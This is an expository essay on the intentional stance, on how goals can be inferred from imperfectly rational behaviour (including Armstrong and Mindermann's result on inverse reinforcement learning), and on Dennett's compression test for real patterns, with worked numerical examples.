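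This seems a better test than the one that excluded the lectern, because it depends less on what the observer happens to know. It also narrows the dispute about thermostats. The improved thermostat meets Bennett's condition, since a shivering guest, a spoken complaint and a date in December have nothing in common as stimuli except their bearing on whether the room is warm enough. The ordinary thermostat does not meet it. Bennett accepted that unity comes in degrees, but he thought some things can have too little of it to qualify at all.

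### Original, derived and "as if"

No degree of unity would satisfy John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he noted that people say an automatic door knows when to open and a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He considered these remarks metaphors, which come naturally because tools extend their users' purposes. He wrote that his car and adding machine literally understand nothing, and that a computer running a program also understands nothing. His objection would stand even if the intentional stance predicted the computer perfectly. It applies to any program, not just to those that reach the right answers in the wrong way, such as by looking up stored replies.

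Searle distinguished between intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality, according to Jafarov's (2019) dissertation on his work. "Intrinsic" is Searle's word for the original intentionality that critics deny to the chess computer. He grounded the derived intentionality of words in this more basic intentionality of the mind or brain, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*. As-if intentionality is not really intentionality. We might say that lightning "wants" to reach the ground, but it has no state that is about the ground, even in the derived way that a word is about something.

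Dennett's best-known reply concerns a soft-drink machine. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) calls its coin detector a "two-bitser", after an American slang term for a quarter. A quarter puts the detector into a state that Dennett labeled Q. Certain worthless slugs do too, and people call those cases errors. The device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, because of what its designers and owners want from it.

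The machine's state can change its meaning if someone moves the two-bitser to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. If a Panamanian franchise holder chooses the two-bitser because it detects quarter-balboas, the state it enters when it accepts a coin now means that a quarter-balboa is present. A US quarter then counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, the state it enters when it accepts its first coin means nothing, at least until somebody puts the machine to use.

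Searle could accept all this about a vending machine, but Dennett extended it to people. He imagined someone who wants to be alive in the year 2401 and hibernates inside a robot. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots without guidance. On Searle's view, the robot's plans have at most derived intentionality, because it exists only to serve the sleeper. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, then human intentionality is derived too, from natural selection. Natural selection left no written record of what anything is for, so when two readings of a mental state fit its function equally well, no deeper fact determines which is correct.

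The argument relies on an ambiguity in "derived". Natural selection caused people to have brains that can form beliefs. A shopping list depends on people in another way, because its marks mean something only to those who use them as writing. Anna's belief is about the bus whether or not anyone reads it. Searle, who held that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, can therefore accept the evolutionary account and deny that it makes beliefs resemble shopping lists. But the robot also keeps planning when nobody reads its internal states. To exclude it, Searle has to rely on his separate claim that only something with causal powers equal to a brain's can have intentionality, and the robot's origin doesn't support that claim.

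Bennett raised three objections to the vending machine example. First, natural selection concerns an animal's origins, whereas the machine's owners can change its purpose at any time. Second, the machine is so simple that one can say it never makes errors without having to say the same about animals. Third, it has no goal. A thermostat at least acts because doing so will bring about a certain temperature, but a vending machine does nothing to get coins. If its goal were to get rid of drinks, every coin that worked would serve that goal equally well, so accepting one would never be a mistake.

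Dennett replied that he had chosen something worse than a thermostat so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about its errors. He challenged his critics to say what more complicated systems have that could give rise to such a fact, and he did not think Bennett had done so.

Bennett had offered an answer, however. Suppose an animal snaps at flies, and sometimes at bits of bark that the wind blows past. It may take the bark for a fly, or it may be after anything small and dark, in which case it makes no mistake. Bennett suggested looking at the rest of its behavior. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it has flies as a goal, and it was wrong about the bark. This evidence requires no knowledge of evolution, and people were attributing beliefs to one another long before they had any. A two-bitser, though, has no other behavior to examine.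 Bennett accepted that the method will not always give a single answer. If the animal never meets anything else as small and nourishing as a fly, its behavior may not settle whether it wants flies in particular or any food of that kind.

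## The rationality assumption and agents that make mistakes

To call an act a mistake, an observer needs some view of what the agent was trying to do. An animal that snaps at a scrap of bark, for example, has made a mistake only if it was after a fly. Observers usually work out what a person is trying to do by assuming that the person is going about it sensibly, and the intentional stance makes this assumption from the start. But people forget things, get sums wrong and eat what they know will make them ill, and a method that assumes rationality seems unable to describe them when they do.

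### Why the method needs rationality at all

In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett took up an argument from Quine and Roderick Chisholm that can be illustrated by a man sheltering under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. It is evidence that he wants to stay dry, the other thing we would naturally infer, only if he believes that it is raining and that the tree will keep the rain off him.

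An interpreter who drops the assumption of rationality can pair any belief with any desire. If a man stands under a tree in the rain, the interpreter can say that he wants to get soaked, knows that he would get soaked in the open, and stays under the tree anyway. If he then walks out into the rain, the interpreter can say that he wanted to stay dry and acted against his own wishes. No behavior could count against either explanation, and neither helps predict what he will do next. Dennett argued in 1971 that an interpreter who cannot rule out utterly stupid acts has no predictive power.

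This shows that interpretation needs some rule connecting beliefs and desires to acts, but not that the rule must be one of rationality. Suppose people regularly overestimate the risk of rare disasters. Someone who knows this can predict that they will buy too much flood insurance, and the prediction is as definite as one that assumes they judge the risk correctly. The special advantage of a rule of rationality is that a predictor can often work out what it requires without studying the person first.

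### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Dennett's method would make ordinary mistakes impossible to describe. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) pointed out that an ideally rational system would have no contradictory beliefs and would believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. He then described a neighborhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. On Dennett's account of failed predictions, Stich should first suspect that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. But Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head.

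Desires raise the same difficulty. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. He obviously wanted it, but we can't attribute that desire to him if a system has only the desires it ought to have.

The loss would extend to psychology. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich reports an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which only five of 128 students chose the right cards to test a rule. In the usual version of this task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Most people turn over the vowel, but few turn over the odd number, even though a vowel on its back would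 break the rule. Psychologists describe such results by saying what the students believed and what they failed to infer. If only ideally rational systems have beliefs, these descriptions make no sense.

Stich thought that people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves, not with an ideal. On his view, to say that someone believes it will rain is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "It will rain" sincerely. How similar the states are depends partly on what further conclusions each person would draw. Someone who makes a familiar mistake would still draw most of the same conclusions as the speaker, who can therefore still attribute a belief to them, but if the mistake is bizarre, the speaker has no comparable state of their own to refer to.

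He illustrated the difference with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognize as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. That excuses Oscar, although an ideal reasoner would have seen the danger. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He says that he had memorized the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to give the order. We can't imagine making this mistake, as we can with Oscar's. Nobody would accept Otto's explanation, and an inquiry would look for a hidden motive.

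These cases count heavily against the ideal of perfect logic, but they support likeness less clearly, because a more modest standard of rationality also distinguishes Oscar from Otto. Oscar drew every conclusion anyone could have expected of him, while Otto missed one that took no effort.

### Dennett's reply

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) answered that he relied on a loose, everyday sense of what it is reasonable to think and do, and had never meant to define rationality as perfect consistency or as believing every consequence of one's beliefs. In his more detailed version of the lemonade story, a glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the error, the boy will probably look surprised, apologize and hand over two more cents. We expect this because we take him to believe that he gave the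 right change, to know how to subtract 12 from 25 when he thinks about it, and to want to be honest. From the intentional stance, we can therefore predict nearly everything about the episode except the boy's mistake.

The boy's slip is harder to describe. He may have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or he may just have lost track. Dennett held that there may be no fact about which false belief he had. An explanation of the slip would then have to come from the design stance, which might describe how the boy does arithmetic and where the procedure goes wrong.

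He also doubted that likeness could replace the rationality assumption. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what they will do when the wind blows can answer only by using what they know about bridges. Similarly, working out what one would believe in someone else's place requires knowing what it makes sense to believe there.

The reply shows that the intentional stance still applies to the boy despite one error, but its account of the error is less convincing. If the boy is bad at sums, he should make more mistakes when the price is 12 cents than when it is 10, and some of them should favor the customer. These are predictions about which false beliefs he will form, and the customer can make them without knowing how the boy does arithmetic. Calling them design-stance predictions only changes the label. It is also sometimes clear which belief was false. A child who answers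 "11" every time someone asks for 25 minus 12 believes that the answer is 11. It is plausible that there is no fact about which belief was false when the error is a careless slip, since a slip may have no other effect on what he says or does.

Stich distinguished a "hard line" in Dennett's work, which minimizes the gap between real people and the ideal, from a "soft line", which allows for intentional systems with particular limits on memory or reasoning. Dennett's writings support both, but the soft line is better. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, also from 1981, Dennett granted that people correct their attributions using what they have learned about how others actually think, though he insisted that this knowledge rests on a normative framework.

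Evolution cannot support the hard line. Dennett had argued that natural selection gives us reason to expect rational creatures, but Stich replied that selection favors useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything that resembles the food it ate will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may still outlive a more careful reasoner. One could define a rational belief as whatever selection favors, but the predictor would then have to study the animal's body, surroundings and history before predicting anything, which is the work the intentional stance was supposed to avoid.

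Stich also asked whether anyone knows what a creature ought to believe. Should Descartes have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets around? Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food? These questions are a serious problem for a general theory of rationality, but they matter less to a neighbor predicting a commuter's behavior, who only has to know what it makes sense for the commuter to do when a bus stop has moved.

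### How much rationality is enough

In *True Believers*, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, Dennett advised starting in practice from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate. But he had earlier resisted writing any fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal with no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

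The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a standard that needs no such number. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he argued that a believer has to make some of the sound inferences available from its beliefs, though it need not make all of them, and has to attempt some of the actions that would serve its desires. His reason was that people have limited time and limited minds. Nobody can reasonably demand, for example, that a believer check a hundred independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. There are about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need some 40 trillion years.

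Cherniak's standard explains why Oscar and the lemonade seller both count as believers, but it helps little with prediction because it requires only "some" inferences and doesn't specify which. To predict that the boy will manage 25 minus 10 but may fail at 25 minus 12, one also needs to know which inferences people find easy.

A finding by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how such knowledge can predict people's answers better than the assumption of perfect rationality. In 1983 they described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of respondents chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

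The result refutes the prediction that people will always follow the laws of probability, even when the calculation is trivial, but it does not show that people are too irrational for anyone to attribute beliefs to them. Explaining their answers requires assuming that they understood the description, remembered it and thought Linda sounded like a feminist. The error is also highly regular. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by proposing that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of a typical case, a rule that predicts similar errors elsewhere. Some critics have suggested that respondents took "probable" to mean something more like "plausible", or took the first option to mean that Linda was not a feminist. On those readings, the answers contain less error than they seem to. Deciding how much error there was again requires deciding what the respondents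 were trying to do.

### A formula for imperfect choice

Economists and computer scientists often allow for mistakes by supposing that people choose better actions more often, but not always. An agent of this kind is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. It picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of the action to the agent and β measures the agent's reliability. Dividing by the total over all the available actions turns these quantities into probabilities:

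P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b))

If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent picks the best action more consistently. If β is negative, the agent favors actions that are worse for it.

Suppose that action A has value 2, action B has value 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. The probability of A is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73 percent. An observer who watches the agent long enough can measure this percentage as accurately as they like. They cannot work backward from it to the values, because other agents behave in exactly the same way:

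| Value of A | Value of B | β | βQ for A and B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 73% |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 and 1 | 73% |

Only the product of β and the value affects behavior. The agent in the second row cares twice as much about getting A instead of B, but is half as reliable. The agent in the third row would be better off with B, but usually chooses A because it tends to pick the worse option.

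The difference between the first two rows matters to anyone who has to weigh one person's interests against another's, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know which action the agent prefers. The third row matters to everybody, because a helper who assumes the first row will give the agent more of A, which will make the agent worse off if the third row is correct.

An observer can get an answer by fixing β in advance, but the answer then depends on the mistakes being random. Suppose Smith buys the chocolate on 73 of every 100 visits to the shop. With β set to 1, the formula implies that buying the bar is worth one unit more to him than leaving it, even counting the hives. A thousand more such visits would only make the observer more confident of this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that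 noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does, but that it becomes inaccurate when people repeatedly err in the same direction.

### Why simplicity does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do, could succeed if the machine didn't know in advance how people make mistakes. They modeled a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns any reward function into behavior, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The machine sees neither, but to make its task as easy as possible, they assumed it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation,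 so further observation couldn't help.

Any reward function fits this behavior, because for any set of wants, one can define a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behavior. The lemonade seller might want world peace, or to get rid of his lemonade, and have a planner that makes him sell it for 12 cents. This theorem formalizes the interpreter's problem with the man under the tree.

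The mistake could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how serious by regret, which is how far someone's results fall short of the best they could have had. They use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is a candidate reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. The main result is that simplicity does not help here, even though a boy who wants to give the right change and subtracts badly seems a much simpler idea than a boy who wants world peace and sells lemonade. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed reference computer.

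Three absurd accounts of the boy are nearly as simple as any account can be. In one, he wants nothing and just behaves as he does. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does, including giving two cents too little. In the third, he always picks the action he hates most.

The proof compares program lengths. In any account that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the boy's behavior, so the shortest program for his behavior cannot be much longer than the shortest program for the account. But a few extra lines turn a program for his behavior into one of the absurd accounts. For the perfectly rational boy, those lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and specify a planner that chooses the action with the highest reward. A sensible account can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than the absurd ones.

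A similar argument covers the third row of the table. If we reverse everything the boy wants in the sensible account, and also reverse his planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever he wants, the two reversals cancel out. His behavior stays the same, and the program grows only slightly. We therefore cannot reliably distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites by choosing the simplest account.

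These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the single digit 0 and every other account is enormously long, but the designer would already have to know the right answer.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. This example is weak by itself, because any program that reproduces what people pay must already contain the size of the effect. The extra information lies in deciding which part of the price is a mistake, and on this point their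 evidence is better. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, sometimes changing their minds when someone argues with them. Nobody has measured how much longer this makes the sensible account, but the result about reversed goals does not depend on the sensible account being more complex.

The theorem also affects Dennett's reply about the lemonade stand. The boy's surprise and his two extra cents don't establish that he had made a mistake, because they are more behavior, and the observer in the theorem already knows how the boy reacts to being corrected. A perfectly rational boy might want to give 11 cents to a customer who says nothing, and to blush and pay two cents more to one who complains.

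Describing people as agents may still be useful for prediction. The shortest program for the boy's behavior might well represent prices, customers and something like a goal of getting paid. The absurd account would then run that same program and call its output a preference. But the theorem gives reason to doubt that searching for a short description will also reveal which parts of the behavior express the boy's goals and which are errors. Someone who wants to help the boy has to make this distinction, though it isn't needed to predict what he will do.

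### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The assumptions can be simple. In the table, knowing that β is positive rules out the third row. Knowing that β equals 1 also rules out the second row and fixes the difference in value between A and B at one unit.

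One way to estimate β is to watch people pursue a known goal. Suppose a woman plays a game for money and, 73 percent of the time, chooses an option worth one unit more than the alternative. Her β is then 1. If she later chooses tea over coffee 88 percent of the time, the formula implies that tea is worth two units more to her. This works only if she is as reliable in the café as she was in the game, and her choice of drinks cannot show whether she is.

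Armstrong and Mindermann saw two problems with the alternative of treating biases as sensible ways of saving effort that would have served people well in the environment where they evolved. They considered this extremely difficult to carry out, and they rejected its assumption that people want roughly what evolution favored. A man who gets a vasectomy, for example, has not usually made a mistake, even though evolution did not favor vasectomies.

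Other researchers build particular limits into the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues modeled short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards so much weight that preferences reverse when a temptation gets close. Their method infers the bias and the preferences together. Suppose Smith takes a longer route through the shop to avoid the chocolate, but buys a bar whenever he has to stand in line beside it. He would have no reason to take the detour if he simply wanted chocolate, but both acts make sense if he prefers to stay healthy and gives in at close range. The method can infer this because the model excludes the possibility that Smith enjoys long routes for their own sake.

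Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled agents that plan only a limited distance ahead. Such an agent searches for a while, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again. It may open a door with its only key and discover too late that it needed the key for another door. A program observing the agent keeps many hypotheses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan, and updates their probabilities after every action. The program inferred goals more accurately than standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning, even from failed attempts. A noisily rational model would have to treat the wasted key as a random slip, but the planning model can explain it as a reasonable step for an agent that had not looked far enough ahead.

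People also differ in how far ahead they look. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred how much computation each agent does along with its goals. They tested their model on routes through a maze, on what people say when they want a listener to pick out an object, and on moves from human chess games. It predicted behavior at least as well as the noisily rational formula in all three, and its estimates of how much computation chess players did were correlated with the players' skill. Because there is little doubt about what chess players want, chess is a good test of whether a model can measure someone's limits, but not of whether it can discover an unknown goal.

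People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Infants already seem to expect others to take efficient routes to their goals. Stich's proposal could supply another such assumption, that other people want roughly what I would want in their place and make roughly the mistakes I would make. Customers who have made arithmetic mistakes themselves will readily conclude that the boy meant to give the right change. But this method is only as reliable as people's knowledge of their own goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's stated values can change with the order of the questions.

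## Compression as the test of a real pattern

Armstrong and Mindermann compared accounts of the lemonade seller by the length of the shortest program that would produce each one. Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real uses the same measure. In *Real Patterns*, he applied it first to printed dots, where the arithmetic is easy to check.

### Six frames of 900 dots

Dennett used one computer program to print six frames, each a rectangle of ten rows of 90 dots. The program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and repeats this across each row, so a clean frame shows five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern Dennett called bar code. The program also adds noise, at 1 percent in frame D, 10 percent in B, 25 percent in A and C, 33 percent in E and 50 percent in F. If these figures give the share of dots that the program flips between black and white, each dot in F is as likely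 to be wrong as right, which fits Dennett's remark that nobody can tell F from pure noise.

Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who can't see it. The sender can use a bit map, which lists the color of every dot in order at one bit per dot. This takes 900 bits for any frame. A sender who has noticed the bars can instead state the rule and then the exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if some exact description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He imagined rewriting frame B in hexadecimal, with one digit for every four dots. The pattern would still be there, but he thought people would hardly be able to tell the digits from a random series. Someone who counted the digits could, because more than half would be F or 0, compared with one in eight in a random series.

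The saving depends on how the sender reports the exceptions. The simplest way is to list their positions. Each position takes ten bits, since nine bits can number only 512 of the 900 dots. Frame D has nine exceptions, which take 90 bits. The 90 exceptions in frame B take 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and the sender must still state the rule. By this method only D contains a pattern, although the bars in B are easy to see.

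Such a list is wasteful because it also conveys an order. The receiver needs to know only which 90 dots are exceptions, but specifying one order out of all the possible ones takes about 459 bits. Sender and receiver can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a numbered catalogue of every way to pick k dots out of 900. The sender then gives k, which takes about ten bits, and the number of the right entry, which takes log2 C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of entries in the catalogue.

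| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list each position | Bits with the catalogue | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (D) | 9 | 90 | 70 | 820 |
| 10% (B) | 90 | 900 | 418 | 472 |
| 25% (A, C) | 225 | 2,250 | 725 | 165 |
| 33% (E) | 297 | 2,970 | 818 | 72 |
| 50% (F) | 450 | 4,500 | 895 | none |

The last column subtracts the catalogue entry and the ten bits for k from 900. With the catalogue, the saving disappears only at 50 percent noise, so whether four of the six frames can be compressed depends on the code. Dennett described listing the exceptions, but he expected the description of F to be only trivially longer than the bit map. That is true of the catalogue, but a list of F's exceptions would be five times as long as the bit map.

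Stating the rule also takes bits. In frame E it has to fit into 72 bits, enough for only nine characters at eight bits each, such as "ten black". But if sender and receiver already share a code for stripes, they need only about eight bits to specify a width and a starting color. Whether E contains bar code therefore depends on what they agreed on beforehand. Their agreement matters less as the data grow. In a frame of 900,000 dots with the same noise, the bars would save about 76,000 bits, far more than any reasonable statement of the rule would need.

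### The shortest program

We can avoid depending on one sender's code by looking for the shortest description that any computer program could provide. Dennett took this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series of digits as random if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the series. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the series. Suñé and Martínez write in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Chaitin, Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff reached this account of randomness independently. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

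Most series are random in this sense because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2^900 possible frames but fewer than 2^890 programs shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

*Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* acknowledges the objection that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The usual answer is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if its program begins with a description of the other machine. That description has a fixed length, which limits how much the complexity of any series can differ between the two computers. The difference hardly matters for very long series, but it might for a frame of 900 dots, since describing the other machine could easily take more than 900 bits.

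Another difficulty is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every series. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines that go through all possible series, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The enlarged program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a series that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. So finding a short description of a series proves that it has a pattern, but failing to find one usually doesn't prove that it has none.

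A search could easily miss a short description of frame F. The frame's noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, which Dennett pointed out in a footnote is a short program. Anyone who had the generator and its starting value could work out which dots it had flipped, flip them back, and recover perfect bars. If the frame were large enough to make the generator's length unimportant, the bar-code rule, the generator and the starting value could together form a very short description of F. Dennett considered the pattern in F degenerate and thought the phrase "indiscernible pattern" close to self-contradictory. But his criterion counts descriptions that nobody can concoct, so it seems to allow indiscernible patterns.

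### Giving each frame a name

A sender and receiver who call the six frames A to F could send a frame in even fewer bits, since a single letter would convey all 900 dots. Dennett replied that a name counts only as part of a general system that could name any possible frame. There are 2^900 possible frames, so the longest names in such a system must be as long as the bit map.

This shows that most frames can't have short names, but a general system can still give a short name to any single frame we choose. For example, the digit 1 could stand for frame F, and 0 followed by a bit map could stand for any other frame. F's name then takes one bit, and every other name takes 901. But a receiver can interpret the 1 only with a codebook that already contains F's 900 dots. A fair test must either count those bits or fix the code before anyone has seen the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's imagined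 language, in which the right account is a single digit, uses the same trick, which is why the reference computer has to be simple.

### Pattern plus noise as a two-part code

Stating a rule and then its exceptions is an example of a two-part code, which gives "pattern plus noise" an exact meaning. As Suñé and Martínez explain it, the first part describes a set S of possible data, and the second part gives the position of the actual data in a list of the members of S. The total length is

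K(S) + log2 |S|

where K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set and |S| is the number of its members. For frame A, S could contain every frame that differs from perfect bars in exactly 225 dots. Describing this set takes the rule and the number 225, and picking out A takes another 725 bits.

Other sets split the message differently between its two parts. If S contains every possible frame, the first part is almost empty and the second is as long as the bit map. If S contains only frame A, the second part disappears, but the first has to convey every dot. For any data, some set makes the total about as short as the shortest program that produces the data. The data are then a typical member of that set, meaning that there is no shorter way to pick them out than by their position in the list. If the exceptions in frame A were every fourth dot, A would not be typical of the set described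 above, and the sender could shorten the message by hundreds of bits by choosing a smaller set.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points out that anyone can divide any data into any pattern and a remainder. We could describe frame A as a checkerboard with exceptions, but about 450 dots would be exceptions, so the description would save nothing. Compression is supposed to separate the useful divisions from the useless ones, and several divisions of the same data may compress it. McAllister's own example is a survey of sea levels around the world. The sea is about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, so a smooth ellipsoid accounts for most of the variation. The sea is also about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. Adding these regional differences to the ellipsoid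 makes the first part of the code (the pattern) longer and the second part (the remainder) shorter.

Suñé and Martínez doubt that a two-part code can identify individual patterns, because it collects every regularity in the data at once. Geneticists, for instance, study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base C is unusually often followed by G. These islands are a clear pattern, but knowing where they all are would not let anyone write out the genome. Dennett's criterion can accommodate partial patterns if a partial description is judged by the bits it saves. Someone who has noticed only the leftmost bar in frame A, and finds 25 exceptions among its 100 dots, can save about 15 bits on those dots, minus the bits needed to state the rule.

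Their other example is harder to accommodate. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* contains clusters of the bases A and T that recur about every ten bases. The spacing might be ten bases rather than twenty partly by accident. If so, a two-part code would treat the exact spacing as noise, but biologists still regard it as part of the pattern.

### From recorded dots to the next dot

The compression test applies to data that someone already has. Dennett also described a frame as a window on a much larger world of data, and he judged patterns by whether people could profit by betting on the next dot. *Real Pattern Emergence* (Aames 2021) separates the two tests, taking compressibility to establish that a pattern is present and predictive power to establish that it is real. Dennett's statement of the criterion does not make this distinction.

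For data that have already arrived, the two tests give nearly the same result. Suppose a forecaster expects bar code in frame A and gives each predicted color a probability of 75 percent. A standard method uses these forecasts to encode the frame, spending log2(1/p) bits on an outcome with probability p. The 675 correct forecasts then take 0.415 bits each and the 225 errors take two bits each, for a total of 730 bits. The catalogue needed 735 bits, including those used to record the number of exceptions.

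Now suppose the printer stops making bars and the next frame is pure noise. The forecaster is still 75 percent confident but is right only half the time, so the same code takes about 1,087 bits. That is 187 more than it would take without the rule, which had saved 170 bits on the first frame.

A short description of the past can fail in this way because the regularity was a coincidence, as when a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, or because the process has changed. Coincidence is very unlikely when the compression is large, since the chance that a random frame can be compressed by more than 100 bits is less than one in 2^100. But no amount of compression of old data can rule out a change in the process.

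McAllister denies that failed predictions count against a pattern's reality. If a pattern fits one dataset with 25 percent noise and the next with 30 percent, he argues, we have only learned that the second dataset is noisier, and it would be arbitrary to set the limit for reality at 25 percent. This seems right about 25 and 30 percent, but 50 percent is not an arbitrary limit for dots that are either black or white, because at that level the pattern predicts them no better than a coin toss.

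He also objects to compression as a test because the same cause might produce the same regularity in two experiments, but in the second, other causes might interfere so much that a bogus pattern compresses the data better. Dennett's criterion does not require a real pattern to be the best one available, so the regularity could still count as real as long as it saved some bits. With enough interference it would save none, as happens to the bars in frame F. This is a serious objection if a real pattern has to be evidence of a particular cause. But Dennett was asking whether the data contain anything that a description can exploit, and the answer should depend on the noise.

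### From dots to gliders to beliefs

In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse explains that Dennett took criteria for finding patterns in data and adapted them to patterns in the world. Dennett used the Game of Life as an intermediate step.

Gliders pass the test even in a single snapshot. On a grid of a million cells, specifying five ON cells takes about 93 bits, even with a catalogue of every possible set of five. A glider can look 16 different ways, depending on its direction and its stage in a four-step cycle, so a sender who has the concept of a glider needs only 20 bits for its position and four for its appearance. This saves about 69 bits per glider, and the sender has to define the shapes only once.

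In the Game of Life, a grid's first state and Conway's rule generate every later state, so once a program contains these, mentioning gliders cannot make it shorter. It can only reduce the calculation needed to work out later states, which may take a very long time even when the program is very short. Dennett called the compression "stupendous" in the case of the chess-playing pattern, but this too is a saving in calculation. The argument for higher-level patterns therefore also depends on saving calculation, which the bar-code example does not involve.

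These patterns are also harder to find. Anyone can see the bars in frame B, but an observer has to guess that the huge array of Life cells is playing chess before the pattern becomes apparent. Dennett compared the observer to a cryptographer facing new cipher text.

Dennett thought the savings were just as great with people. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck, but trying to predict this by tracing the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless. However, "he will duck" leaves out which way he moves and how fast, so it doesn't describe his movements exactly, whereas "bar code" with a list of exceptions does describe a frame exactly. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) finds a difficulty here. It argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's interpretation of simple high-level models as compressed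 versions of a system's fine-grained behavior, and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

One possible repair is to count the bits that a prediction saves. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, specifying a player's move takes about 4.9 bits. If the player always chooses one of six sensible moves, it takes about 2.6 bits, which saves about 93 bits over 40 moves. Any program that can recognize sensible moves is much longer than that, so including it shortens the total description only over many games.

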